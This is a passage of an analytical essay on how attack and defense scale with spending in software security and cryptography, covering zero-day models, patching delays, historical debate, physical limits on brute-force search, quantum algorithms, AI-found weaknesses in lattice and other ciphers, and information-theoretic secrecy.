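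Equal spending by both sides raises p for both of them. The table compares a system with 20 flaws to one with 2,000.

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Flaws the defender misses, N = 20 | Chance of breach, N = 20 | Flaws the defender misses, N = 2,000 | Chance of breach, N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.8 | 0.18 | 1,980 | nearly 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.997 | 1,000 | nearly 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 20 | nearly 1 |
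| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 0.99999 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 20 flaws, the system is equally safe at p = 0.01, where the attacker finds almost none of them, and at p = 0.99, where the defender misses almost none. A breach is nearly certain in between.

When p is close to 1, the attacker finds nearly every flaw that the defender misses, so the chance of a breach depends mainly on the expected number of missed flaws, N(1 − p), and is about 1 − e^(−N(1 − p)). If p is 99%, that chance is about 18% for a system with 20 flaws and nearly 100% for one with 2,000.

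The extra effort needed to handle a larger N depends on how quickly further searching reduces the number of missed flaws. Suppose all flaws are equally hard to find and each further unit of effort finds a fixed share of those remaining. Going from p = 0.99 to p = 0.9999 then takes only twice the effort and offsets a hundredfold increase in the number of flaws, so a large N would delay the defender's advantage but not prevent it.

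The example also assumes a single flaw is enough for a breach. *The worst truism in information security* points out that defenses such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a small part of the system, can force an attacker to chain several flaws together. If the 20 flaws lie in two layers of 10 and the attacker needs a zero day in each layer, the chance of a breach at p = 0.99 drops from 18% to about 0.9%. At p = 0.5 it is still 89%, so this kind of layering helps much less in the middle of the range.

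### When the last flaws are hard to find

Real flaws vary enormously in how hard they are to find, and a search finds the easy ones first. The dangerous flaws are hard enough for the defender to miss but still possible for the attacker to find. Suppose a system has 1,000 hard flaws, and each side has a 1% chance of finding any given one. The attacker then expects about 10 zero days from these alone, even if the defender has removed all the easy flaws. If both sides spend more, the chance of finding each hard flaw rises for both, and the attacker gains again.

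Lohn and Jackson model the difficulty of finding flaws with a power law, in which the rate of discovery after time t is C × t^(−α). A larger α means that the rate falls faster. If α is above 1, the searcher eventually runs out of flaws to find, whereas below 1 the total found keeps growing without limit. They report that α was between 2 and 4 for a simple form of fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes. It was about 0.4 for participants in bug bounty programs, which pay for reports of flaws.

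OD scaling therefore depends on α. Let S(T) be the number of flaws a searcher expects to find with effort T. If the attacker and the defender search independently with effort T each, together they expect to find S(2T) flaws, of which the defender finds S(T). The difference, S(2T) − S(T), is the expected number of flaws that only the attacker finds, which are its zero days. When α is below 1, this number keeps growing with T, so more spending always favors the attacker, but when α is above 1, it eventually shrinks toward zero.

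An attacker would have about 55 zero days if each side searched for a year, and about 220 if each searched for ten years, according to Lohn and Jackson's figures for human searchers. The searchers would still be finding a new flaw roughly every two weeks at the end of the decade. However, software usually changes during a bounty program, so some flaws found late may not have existed at the start.

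The boundary case is close to a law that Marcel Böhme and colleagues proposed in 2020, which *UltraFuzz* (2020) describes and disputes. Under this law, finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Discoveries then grow with the logarithm of effort, so S(2T) − S(T) is constant and extra spending helps neither side. But *UltraFuzz* reports that well-coordinated machines sped up the search more than in proportion to their number, which may cast doubt on the law.

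In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson made the pessimistic case, mostly by arguing that the people who could fix insecure systems have poor incentives to do so. He also gave a statistical argument that applies even to a well-motivated defender. A program as large as Windows 2000 might have a million bugs, and different testers find different ones, so even an attacker with modest resources can find one that the defender has missed. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Anderson notes, the attacker needs only about a hundred helpers. In the zero-day model, a defender who has found 1,000 of 10,000 security flaws would still be unaware of nine in ten of the flaws the attacker finds.

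Some evidence suggests that a search method can run out of bugs to find. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) reports 4,908 bugs in 675 programs for the Ubuntu operating system after three days of fuzzing. The researchers skipped programs that Google had already fuzzed extensively, because they thought a few more days were highly unlikely to find anything new. But a different method may still find many more bugs. After an AI model found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, Firefox's chief technology officer called the defects "finite" and said that defenders can finally find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*.

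He is right that a program's flaws are finite, at least if its length is fixed. Lohn and Jackson agree, but think finding them all could take many years. For a system at the technology ceiling, a delay of decades or centuries may not matter much, so an unchanging program is one of the better candidates for defensive saturation. Proving that a program has no flaws of a certain kind would make searching for them unnecessary.

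### Repairing what the defender finds

The models so far leave out the work of removing a flaw once it has been found. The defender has to write a fix, check that it is safe, and install it everywhere. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) emphasizes that attackers can adapt to a new defense in real time, while defenders must keep systems running and compatible and avoid breaking anything.

Fixes and new features can also add flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives this as one reason the simple zero-day model doesn't fully match reality. If each fix adds b new flaws on average, clearing N flaws takes N/(1 − b) fixes. For 20 flaws, that is about 22 fixes when b is 0.1 and 200 when b is 0.9. When b reaches 1, the work never ends. A fully developed system could avoid the problem by no longer changing its software, but an AI that continues to learn keeps changing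 itself, and its defenders would have to check those changes.

Installing fixes tends to take longer than writing them. Lohn and Jackson model flaws that become public before a fix exists, assuming that about half of the affected systems install a fix within 100 days of its release. The share of systems that attackers can exploit peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Installing fixes five times faster would help a lot, but writing them instantly would hardly help. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* describes a similar backlog in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for flaws in software. Its 23,019 finds had led to 88 advisories, and 1,006 vulnerabilities were still unpatched.

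Garfinkel and Dafoe's models have only one round, so who finds a flaw first doesn't matter. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models the search as a race. The attacker discovers and exploits a flaw at rate ra, where a is its effort and r is the rate per unit of effort. The defender finds the flaw at rate m. Discovery times are exponentially distributed, so the attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m).

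Doubling both rates does not change that probability. At equal rates, the attacker wins half the races no matter how much the two sides spend, and with 20 separate flaws it is almost certain to win at least one. So OD scaling disappears if both sides start searching a live system at the same time and a single breach decides the conflict.

Extra spending can still shorten a breach. In this model the defender repairs a compromised system at rate μ, so the compromise lasts 1/μ on average, and multiplying μ by ten cuts that to a tenth. This helps if the damage builds up slowly, but not if the attacker needs only a moment to copy a secret or seize control. The defender's best option is to finish searching for flaws before the attacker can reach the system. Lohn and Jackson favor fast search methods because finding many flaws before release leaves fewer for attackers.

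### When one side doesn't keep up

OD scaling describes what happens when both budgets grow together. If only the attacker's budget grows, the attacker gains, at least until the defender has covered everything. Murphy and Stone argue that many companies are in this position. They run old software, install fixes slowly, and have underinvested in security because attackers rarely had the skilled labor to target them. For instance, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. As AI makes attacks cheaper, these companies will face more of them with no better defenses.

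The worked example shows how much this depends on where the defender starts. If the attacker finds each of N flaws with probability p_A and the defender finds each with probability p_D, the chance of a breach is 1 − (1 − p_A(1 − p_D))^N. Suppose again that N is 20. If both probabilities start at 0.01 and the attacker's rises to 0.99, the chance of a breach rises from 18% to nearly 100%. But if the defender's probability is already 0.999, even an attacker who finds every flaw succeeds only 2% of the time.

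An attacker with far more resources can therefore overwhelm a half-finished defense, but gains almost nothing from that advantage once the defense is saturated. Saturation protects a defender much better than a good cost ratio does. It also means that a small system near the technology ceiling might hold out against a much larger one, if the small system has few enough points of attack to cover them all.

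### Does history show a drift toward defense?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the balance between attack and defense rarely changes, even through technological revolutions. If OD scaling were common, we might expect defenders to have gained ground as societies grew richer. His main evidence is that war deaths per head of population fluctuated widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend. He adds that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without hackers taking over the world, and that gene sequencing has become a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

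Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that favors attack or defense may not change the balance of power much. He has also argued that defenders adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made it easier to shoot a president, but the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

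The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths in war do not measure the balance. Strong defenses may increase deaths by prolonging wars, as in the First World War. That war would fit OD scaling well, since huge armies filled the whole Western Front and left few gaps to exploit, but it appears as a peak on Tabarrok's graph of war deaths.

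O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, and he is 99% confident that the four largest political units of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1%. This might suggest a drift toward offense, but states can also grow because they have more resources than their neighbors or govern better. We can't infer from deaths or borders what would have happened at equal spending.

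O'Keefe also notices that the worst wars have become deadlier. Conflicts that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of world population appear on the graph only after 1600, several times a century. A reader objected that wars in the 1600s may have been just as destructive for the countries involved, and that what changed was how many countries fought at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but barely affected the world total. O'Keefe called the objection a good point.

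Tabarrok's explanation also depends on rivals having similar weaknesses. O'Keefe gives the crude example of an AI that poisons the atmosphere. Humans would have to spend enormous amounts on protection, while the poison might do little harm to an AI that no longer needed human labor. This particular asymmetry would be much smaller between two AI systems, because both run on machines.

History is a poor test of offense-defense scaling. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that new weapons kept changing how conflicts were fought while budgets grew, which makes the effect of spending hard to isolate.

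O'Keefe's most important objection is that an attacker may need only a temporary advantage. If an invader wipes out a people, it doesn't help them that defense becomes easier a century later. OD scaling makes this worry more specific, because a defender that starts with low spending must pass through the range where attack is easiest before it reaches saturation. In the worked example, a system that goes from p = 0.01 to p = 0.999 ends up safer than it began, but on the way it passes through p = 0.5, where a breach is almost certain.

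## Does encryption still beat codebreaking at the limits of computation?

Capturing a fortress might take three times the resources that the defender used to build it. With encryption, that ratio can exceed the number of atoms in the galaxy, and the defender chooses how high to make it. If this still holds at the limits of technology, a small AI system could keep a secret from a rival that controlled all the other resources within reach.

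Encryption scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of zeros and ones. The scrambling method can be public as long as the key stays secret. An attacker with no faster method has to use brute-force search, trying possible keys until the message makes sense. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of possible keys.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for parties who share a key, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. Moving to the longer key requires about 40% more computation, which the user hardly notices, and multiplies the number of keys an attacker must search by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. An attacker may do better by bypassing the cipher, either by stealing the key or by exploiting a programming error.

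### The physics of trying every key

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Deep space is at about 2.7 kelvin, and if a computer runs colder than that, refrigeration uses up the energy it saves. At 2.7 kelvin the limit is about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules per bit.

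An ordinary computer erases at least one bit each time it counts to the next key, even before it tests any keys. Counting to 2^128 takes about 10^16 joules, which a one-gigawatt power plant produces in three or four months. The owner of a planet could easily supply that. Counting to 2^256 takes about 3 × 10^54 joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of some 17 million Suns. A Kardashev III civilization, which uses the output of a whole galaxy, would have about 10^37 watts in a galaxy like ours and would need roughly ten billion years to supply that much energy. Counting to 2^512 would take about 10^60 times the energy in the observable universe.

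But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation reversibly, by keeping enough information to run it backward. Reversible computing has no minimum energy per step. A rival at the technology ceiling might have reversible computers, so a cautious defender needs a limit that also covers them.

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since it began. A 400-bit key has about 2.6 × 10^120 possible values, so a computer made of the entire universe and running since the Big Bang could not have tried them all, even at one operation per key.

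Shorter keys have no such guarantee. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* gives the maximum rate of computation as 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is the computer's energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a one-kilogram computer that uses all its mass-energy to compute, that is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, enough to try every 128-bit key in less than a trillionth of a second. A computer with the mass of Jupiter could try every 256-bit key in about a tenth of a second. Nobody knows how to build anything like these computers, and it may well be impossible for reasons the formula doesn't include. But using a longer key takes so little extra computation that a defender doesn't need to know whether they can be built. Lloyd's bound also grows as the universe ages, but adding 30 bits to a key would offset a billionfold increase.

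### Searching with a quantum computer

A quantum computer can hold every possible key in superposition, but measuring it returns only one, at random. Each key has an amplitude, and the chance of measuring that key is the square of its amplitude. In 1996 Lov Grover found a way to increase the amplitude of the correct key.

Suppose there are four keys, each with an amplitude of 1/2 and so a one-in-four chance of being measured. Grover's algorithm first flips the sign of the correct key's amplitude, making it −1/2. The average amplitude is now 1/4. The algorithm then reflects each amplitude about that average, so that 1/2 becomes 0 and −1/2 becomes 1. After one test, a measurement gives the correct key with certainty.

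With N keys, each round adds about 2/√N to the correct key's amplitude, so the search takes about 0.8 × √N rounds. For a 128-bit key that is roughly 2^64 rounds, where an ordinary search might need 2^128. The defender can cancel this advantage by doubling the length of the key. An 800-bit key would take about 2^400 rounds, which is again more than Lloyd's bound. A 1,000-bit key leaves a large margin and fits in a text message.

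No future quantum algorithm will do much better than Grover's at blind search, in which the attacker can only test keys and learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) proved that searching 2^n keys this way takes on the order of 2^(n/2) steps, which Grover's algorithm achieves. Roughly, T tests spread over N = 2^n keys put a total weight of only T/N on the average key. Making that key the correct one changes the computer's final state by at most about 2T/√N, so the computer can't reliably detect it until T is comparable to √N.

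Quantum search also gains less than ordinary search from extra machines. If M quantum computers split the N keys, each still needs about √(N/M) rounds. A million quantum computers therefore finish only a thousand times sooner than one, while a million ordinary computers finish a million times sooner. For this reason, according to *Introduction to Quantum Information Processing*, quantum search loses many of its advantages when enough ordinary computers can work in parallel.

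### Nobody has proved that ciphers are hard to break

All these limits apply to blind search. But an attacker can also study a cipher's published algorithm for shortcuts that rule out many keys at once. Most encryption therefore depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering the primes from the product seems to take an ordinary computer extremely long. Nobody has proved that it must take that long, or that any one-way function exists.

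Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, an open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A computer can quickly check a guessed key against a known message, so if P equals NP, it can also find the key in polynomial time.

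The question was still open in December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, but AI systems have been getting results close to it. On November 23, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The Czech technology site Root.cz reports in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* that computer scientist Scott Aaronson feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

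Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough for encryption, because it would only show that some instances of a problem are hard. A cipher needs almost every key to be hard to find, and its user must be able to create hard problems whose answers they already know. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on which of these things are possible.

| World | What is true there | Encryption that can rely on an attacker's limited computing power |
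|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or near enough in practice | None |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it | None |
| Pessiland | Anyone can generate hard problems, but not together with their solutions | None |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Encryption with shared keys, and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | All of the above, and secret messages between strangers |

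Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key that doesn't help decrypt it. Most of the internet relies on it because a browser and a website usually share no secret beforehand. If we live in Minicrypt, a world where shared-key encryption is possible but public-key encryption is not, an AI system with many distant parts would lose much less than the internet would, since it could give all its parts shared keys before they separated.

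Strangers in Minicrypt would still have a partial substitute for public-key encryption. In the 1970s Ralph Merkle devised a scheme that lets two parties agree on a key over an open line in about N steps each, while an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer needs about N^2 steps to find it. If each party takes 10^15 steps, the eavesdropper needs about 10^30. The defender still has a large advantage, but getting it takes a lot of computation.

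We can infer little from Impagliazzo's worlds about how many steps an attack would take. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond* that the consequences of P = NP for cryptography would depend on how efficiently computers could solve NP problems. An attack that takes n^100 steps on an n-bit key is polynomial, but for a 256-bit key it takes 2^800 steps, which is far slower than blind search.

A result from October 2026 shows how wide this gap can be. OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, along with a faster algorithm. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying logical formulas, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.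 He added that the algorithm gives nothing new for NP problems in general.

Szeider then calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the best version of the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Lloyd estimated that the universe contains 10^90 bits, or about 2^299, so no computer could store a formula large enough for the algorithm to help.

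### What Shor's algorithm breaks

Public-key encryption needs a relationship between the public and private keys, which an attacker can try to exploit. Quantum computers seem to need such structure for their largest speedups. In November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence announced an AI-generated proof that exponential quantum speedups, measured by how often the computer reads its input, are impossible without such structure. The proof had not yet been peer reviewed, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*.

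The most important example is the algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. RSA, a public-key system from the 1970s, uses a public number N that is the product of two secret primes. Shor's algorithm finds the primes using what *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) calls order finding. It picks a number a and looks for the smallest positive r such that a^r leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N.

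For example, let N be 15 and a be 7. The powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the pattern repeats, so r is 4. Half of r is 2, and 7^2 leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, which are the factors of 15. In general, the factors come from the greatest common divisors of N with a^(r/2) − 1 and a^(r/2) + 1. If r is odd or the divisors are trivial, the algorithm tries another a.

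An ordinary computer has no known fast way to find r when N is large. A quantum computer can prepare a superposition of many powers and make their amplitudes interfere, so that the wrong periods mostly cancel and a measurement reveals r. The number of steps grows only as a power of the key length. With simple methods of multiplication, the work needed to break RSA and the work needed to use it both grow roughly as the cube of the key length. Doubling the key length then multiplies both by about eight, so the defender gains no advantage over the attacker.

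Shor's algorithm also solves the discrete logarithm problem, on which elliptic-curve cryptography relies. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key is about as secure as a 3,072-bit RSA key against known attacks by ordinary computers, according to *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026), but a large quantum computer could break both.

Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to do this to real keys, but the estimated size needed keeps falling. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million noisy qubits (quantum bits) and eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Gidney lowered the number of qubits to less than a million, with a running time of less than a week. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) cites a 2026 estimate of 100,000 physical qubits for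 the same task, and another estimate that Shor's algorithm needs at least about 10,000 qubits made from atoms. These figures are based on different kinds of hardware, so they aren't strictly comparable.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that breaking 256-bit elliptic curves would take fewer than half a million physical qubits. AI has begun to help reduce the resources such attacks need. Gidney and Ekerå's design needed 2.7 billion Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive quantum operation, and *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to find circuits that need fewer. Whichever estimate is right, two rivals at the limits of technology would surely have quantum computers this large, so neither could use RSA or elliptic curves to keep secrets from the other.

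### Lattices and the search for a replacement

Post-quantum cryptography is public-key cryptography designed to run on ordinary computers and withstand attacks by quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two of the main post-quantum standards in 2024, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, according to Martin (2026) in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

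Both standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In the underlying problem, learning with errors, the attacker sees many linear equations in some secret numbers, but each answer is slightly wrong. With exact answers, a computer could solve for the secret numbers by adding and subtracting equations. But adding these equations also combines their errors, which soon become large enough to hide the secret numbers.

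The standards build their lattices from repeated algebraic patterns, which make keys smaller and calculations faster but might also help an attacker. A June post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted a statement from the official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, that the best known attacks did not use these patterns.

On November 30, Anthropic published an attack on structured-lattice cryptography, found by an internal research version of its AI model Claude. The most careful account is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of independent cryptographers. A structured lattice has k components, each of size n. For a fixed k, the attack's running time on a quantum computer grows roughly as n^(log n), much more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

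The real standards keep n at 256 and increase k for more security, and the computation the attack needs grows much faster with k than with n. Even for the smallest version of ML-KEM, CIRG estimates that the attack needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Lloyd's bound is about 2^399, so the attack in its present form is out of reach even for a computer the size of the universe. Older attacks on the same standards need vastly less computation but are also impractical.

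In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson at first took the result to mean that the structured lattice problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard." *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a later update in which he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computing resources needed for a larger k. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will threaten the standards. Human mathematicians had not yet independently checked the proofs when Martin wrote. A program had verified the logic, but only AI models had compared the formal statements with what the papers claim.

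Anthropic's other results are better news for defenders. The company says it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. CIRG also considers the findings meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. Designers mostly avoid them today because they are less efficient, but that inefficiency would hardly matter to a system with a planet's worth of computers.

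### Ciphers that AI has weakened

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic had already used Claude to attack other ciphers. One target was HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, and for about $100,000, Claude found a symmetry that reduces the work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but users would have to double the size of their keys to regain the security they expected. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's process, according to Keyfactor, a company that sells cryptographic software.

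AES held up much better. The AI sped up the best known attack on a weakened version, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. That is equivalent to shortening the key by 8 to 10 bits. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, and it doesn't work on the full cipher.

Attacks on ciphers with reduced rounds can also improve suddenly. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds, and the best attack on 13 of them had required 2^86 steps. The AI found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. A defender with spare resources could respond by adding rounds. A version of AES with 100 rounds would take only ten times as much computation as the standard one.

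The worst failures so far have been in public-key schemes with a lot of mathematical structure. An attack that took an hour on a laptop completely broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's earlier competition. Claimed attacks can also be wrong. In July 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum computing, described an algorithm that would have threatened lattice-based schemes in general, but according to Keyfactor other researchers refuted it about two weeks later.

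This record suggests that shared-key encryption is the safer choice. Theory supports this too, because shared-key encryption needs only the weaker assumption that we live in Minicrypt. But 25 years of failed attacks on AES are weak evidence of what a superintelligent rival could find in a thousand years. Aaronson told NPR that cryptography was in "a period of enormous volatility" (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

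At the technology ceiling, the volatility should end, because both sides would know the best attacks and could choose their ciphers accordingly. But a rival could have recorded earlier messages, so the encryption on a secret sent before then has to withstand every attack discovered while the secret still matters.

### How much a better attack costs the defender

A defender usually needs a longer key to resist a faster attack. How much longer depends on how the number of steps in the attack grows with the key length, n. The table shows the key length at which each of several hypothetical attacks would need 10^120 steps, ignoring constant factors.

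| Steps the best attack takes | Key length at which it needs 10^120 steps |
|---|---|
| 2^n (blind search) | about 400 bits |
| 2^(n/2) (Grover's algorithm) | about 800 bits |
| 2^(√n) | about 160,000 bits |
| n^(log₂ n) | about 1 million bits |
| n^3 | 10^40 bits |

Even a present-day phone can easily handle a million-bit key, so the defender could counter any of the first four attacks with a longer key. Only the polynomial attack in the last row would require an impractical key, since 10^40 bits stored at a hundred atoms each would fill an asteroid more than 20 kilometers across. The defender would therefore keep the advantage despite a great deal of progress in codebreaking, as long as there is some cipher for which codebreakers don't find a polynomial attack with a small exponent.

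The defender doesn't have to know in advance which cipher that is. It can encrypt a message with ten unrelated ciphers in turn, using an independent key for each. The attacker then has to break all ten, whereas attackers can normally look for the weakest point. CIRG recommends such hybrids for present-day systems. If each cipher had an independent 50% chance of containing a fatal flaw, all ten would fail only about one time in a thousand. The chances aren't really independent, though, because if no one-way functions exist, all ten ciphers will be breakable.

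### Secrecy that does not depend on computing power

Information-theoretic security would survive even in Algorithmica. The oldest example is the one-time pad, which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved secure in a 1949 paper. The sender and receiver share a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender flips the message's bits wherever the pad has a 1, the receiver flips the same bits back, and both then destroy the pad bits they used.

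Brute-force search reveals only the message's length here, even with unlimited computing power, because trying every pad produces every possible message of that length. One pad turns the intercepted text into "ATTACK," another turns it into "DEFEND," and the attacker has no reason to prefer either.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key with at least as much randomness as the message contains information. The parties cannot use the same pad twice, because an attacker could then combine the two intercepted texts so that the pad cancels out. Soviet officials reused pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read some of their messages.

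One-time pads are expensive for humans to make and deliver, so they have had only a few special uses. At the technology ceiling they could be very cheap. If each bit takes a hundred atoms, a kilogram of carbon can store about 5 × 10^23 bits, enough to encrypt a link carrying a trillion bits per second for 16,000 years. But somebody has to carry one copy of the pad from one end of the link to the other and guard both copies. Security then depends on keeping the attacker from intercepting the delivery instead of on an unproved assumption about mathematics.

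A one-time pad doesn't prevent tampering. An attacker who knows where a number appears in the message can change it by flipping bits there, without reading anything else. In 1981 Mark Wegman and Larry Carter published an authentication method that works however much computing power the attacker has.

One version treats the message as a list of L numbers, m₁ to m_L, and attaches a tag:

tag = m₁r + m₂r² + … + m_L r^L + s (mod p)

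Here p is a large prime, r is a secret number that the two parties can reuse, and s is a fresh secret number for each message. A forger who changes the message has to guess how the tag changes, and any guess is right for at most L of the p possible values of r. With p near 2^128 and a message of about 17 gigabytes, L is about 2^30, so a forgery succeeds with probability at most 2^-98. Each message uses 128 bits of fresh key, however long it is. Extra computing power doesn't help the forger, and every failed attempt alerts the receiver.

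Two parties who have run out of shared key can make more with quantum key distribution, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed in 1984. The sender encodes each random bit in a single photon, using one of two encodings chosen at random. The receiver measures each photon in one of two ways, also chosen at random. Afterward they announce their choices, though not the bits, and keep only the bits for which the choices matched.

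An eavesdropper who measures the photons has to guess too. A wrong guess disturbs the photon, so intercepting and resending every photon causes errors in about a quarter of the bits that the parties keep. If they compare 100 of those bits, the chance of seeing no error is (3/4)^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion. If there are few enough errors, the parties correct them and compress the remaining bits into a shorter key about which the eavesdropper knows almost nothing.

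The parties have to authenticate their announcements, or an attacker could pose as each of them to the other. They can do this with Wegman and Carter's method, but it requires a short shared key at the start, so quantum key distribution can extend a secret but can't create one between complete strangers. They could instead sign the announcements with a computational scheme. An attacker would then have to break the scheme during the exchange, because breaking it later would reveal nothing.

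The guarantee also requires that quantum mechanics is correct, the random choices are truly unpredictable, and the equipment behaves as the proof assumes. Device-independent versions relax the last requirement by testing for correlations that no device could produce from bits fixed in advance, but they are much harder to run.

Distance also limits quantum key distribution. Good optical fiber transmits about 1% of photons over 100 kilometers, but only one in 10^20 over 1,000 kilometers. A source that emits a billion photons per second would get one through the longer fiber about every 3,000 years. Quantum repeaters, which link many short segments, could in principle solve this. An attacker can still stop the key from arriving by cutting the fiber or measuring every photon. Two parties with no unused pad would then have to fall back on ciphers that nobody has proved secure.

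## Does unbreakable encryption make an AI system unbreakable?

Unbreakable encryption doesn't make an AI system unbreakable, though it does force a rival to attack in some other way. Suppose a system encrypts everything it sends and stores, using ciphers that no rival can break. An attacker who cuts the cable between two of its sites learns nothing about their messages but stops the sites from working together. The attacker could also destroy the computers, alter the program that does the encrypting, or trick the system into sending a harmful order itself.

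The security of today's ciphers is in some doubt. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the US National Security Agency called recent discoveries by AI companies, along with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat." The agency and two other US government bodies said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat from the advances in AI. Even if some ciphers are never broken, any other part of the system can still fail.

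### What cryptography guarantees

Encryption keeps a message secret, and an authentication tag reveals any change to it. A digital signature, or a tag made with a shared key, also shows that the sender had the right key.

A sender with the right key isn't necessarily the right sender. A rival that steals a commander's key can forge orders that pass every test. A bad order also passes if the rival persuades the commander to sign it. An attacker can also record a genuine order and send it again a year later, so the parties have to number or date their messages. Numbering lets the receiver detect that a message is missing, but not recover it.

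No cipher can guarantee availability, meaning that data and services are there when their owner needs them. In a ransomware attack, criminals even use encryption to take availability away. They encrypt a victim's files with a key that only they have and demand payment for it. The victim needs a copy of the files that the criminals can't reach, and a better cipher would not help.

Encryption also doesn't hide that two sites are communicating. A rival might infer from a sudden burst of messages that an attack is coming. The defender can prevent this by sending a constant stream of random data and mixing real messages into it. If real messages make up 1% of the stream, the link must carry 100 times as much data as it otherwise would.

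### Using data without exposing it

A computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and an attacker who controls the computer can read the data at that point. Some encryption schemes avoid this by letting the computer work on data that stays encrypted. For example, the owner can hide the number 5 by adding a secret 100, and hide 7 by adding a secret 200. A computer that sees only 105 and 207 can add them to get 312, and the owner subtracts 300 to get 12. In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way to do any computation on encrypted data, not just addition. Such schemes take far more computation than working on the plain data, and their security relies on unproved assumptions about lattices.

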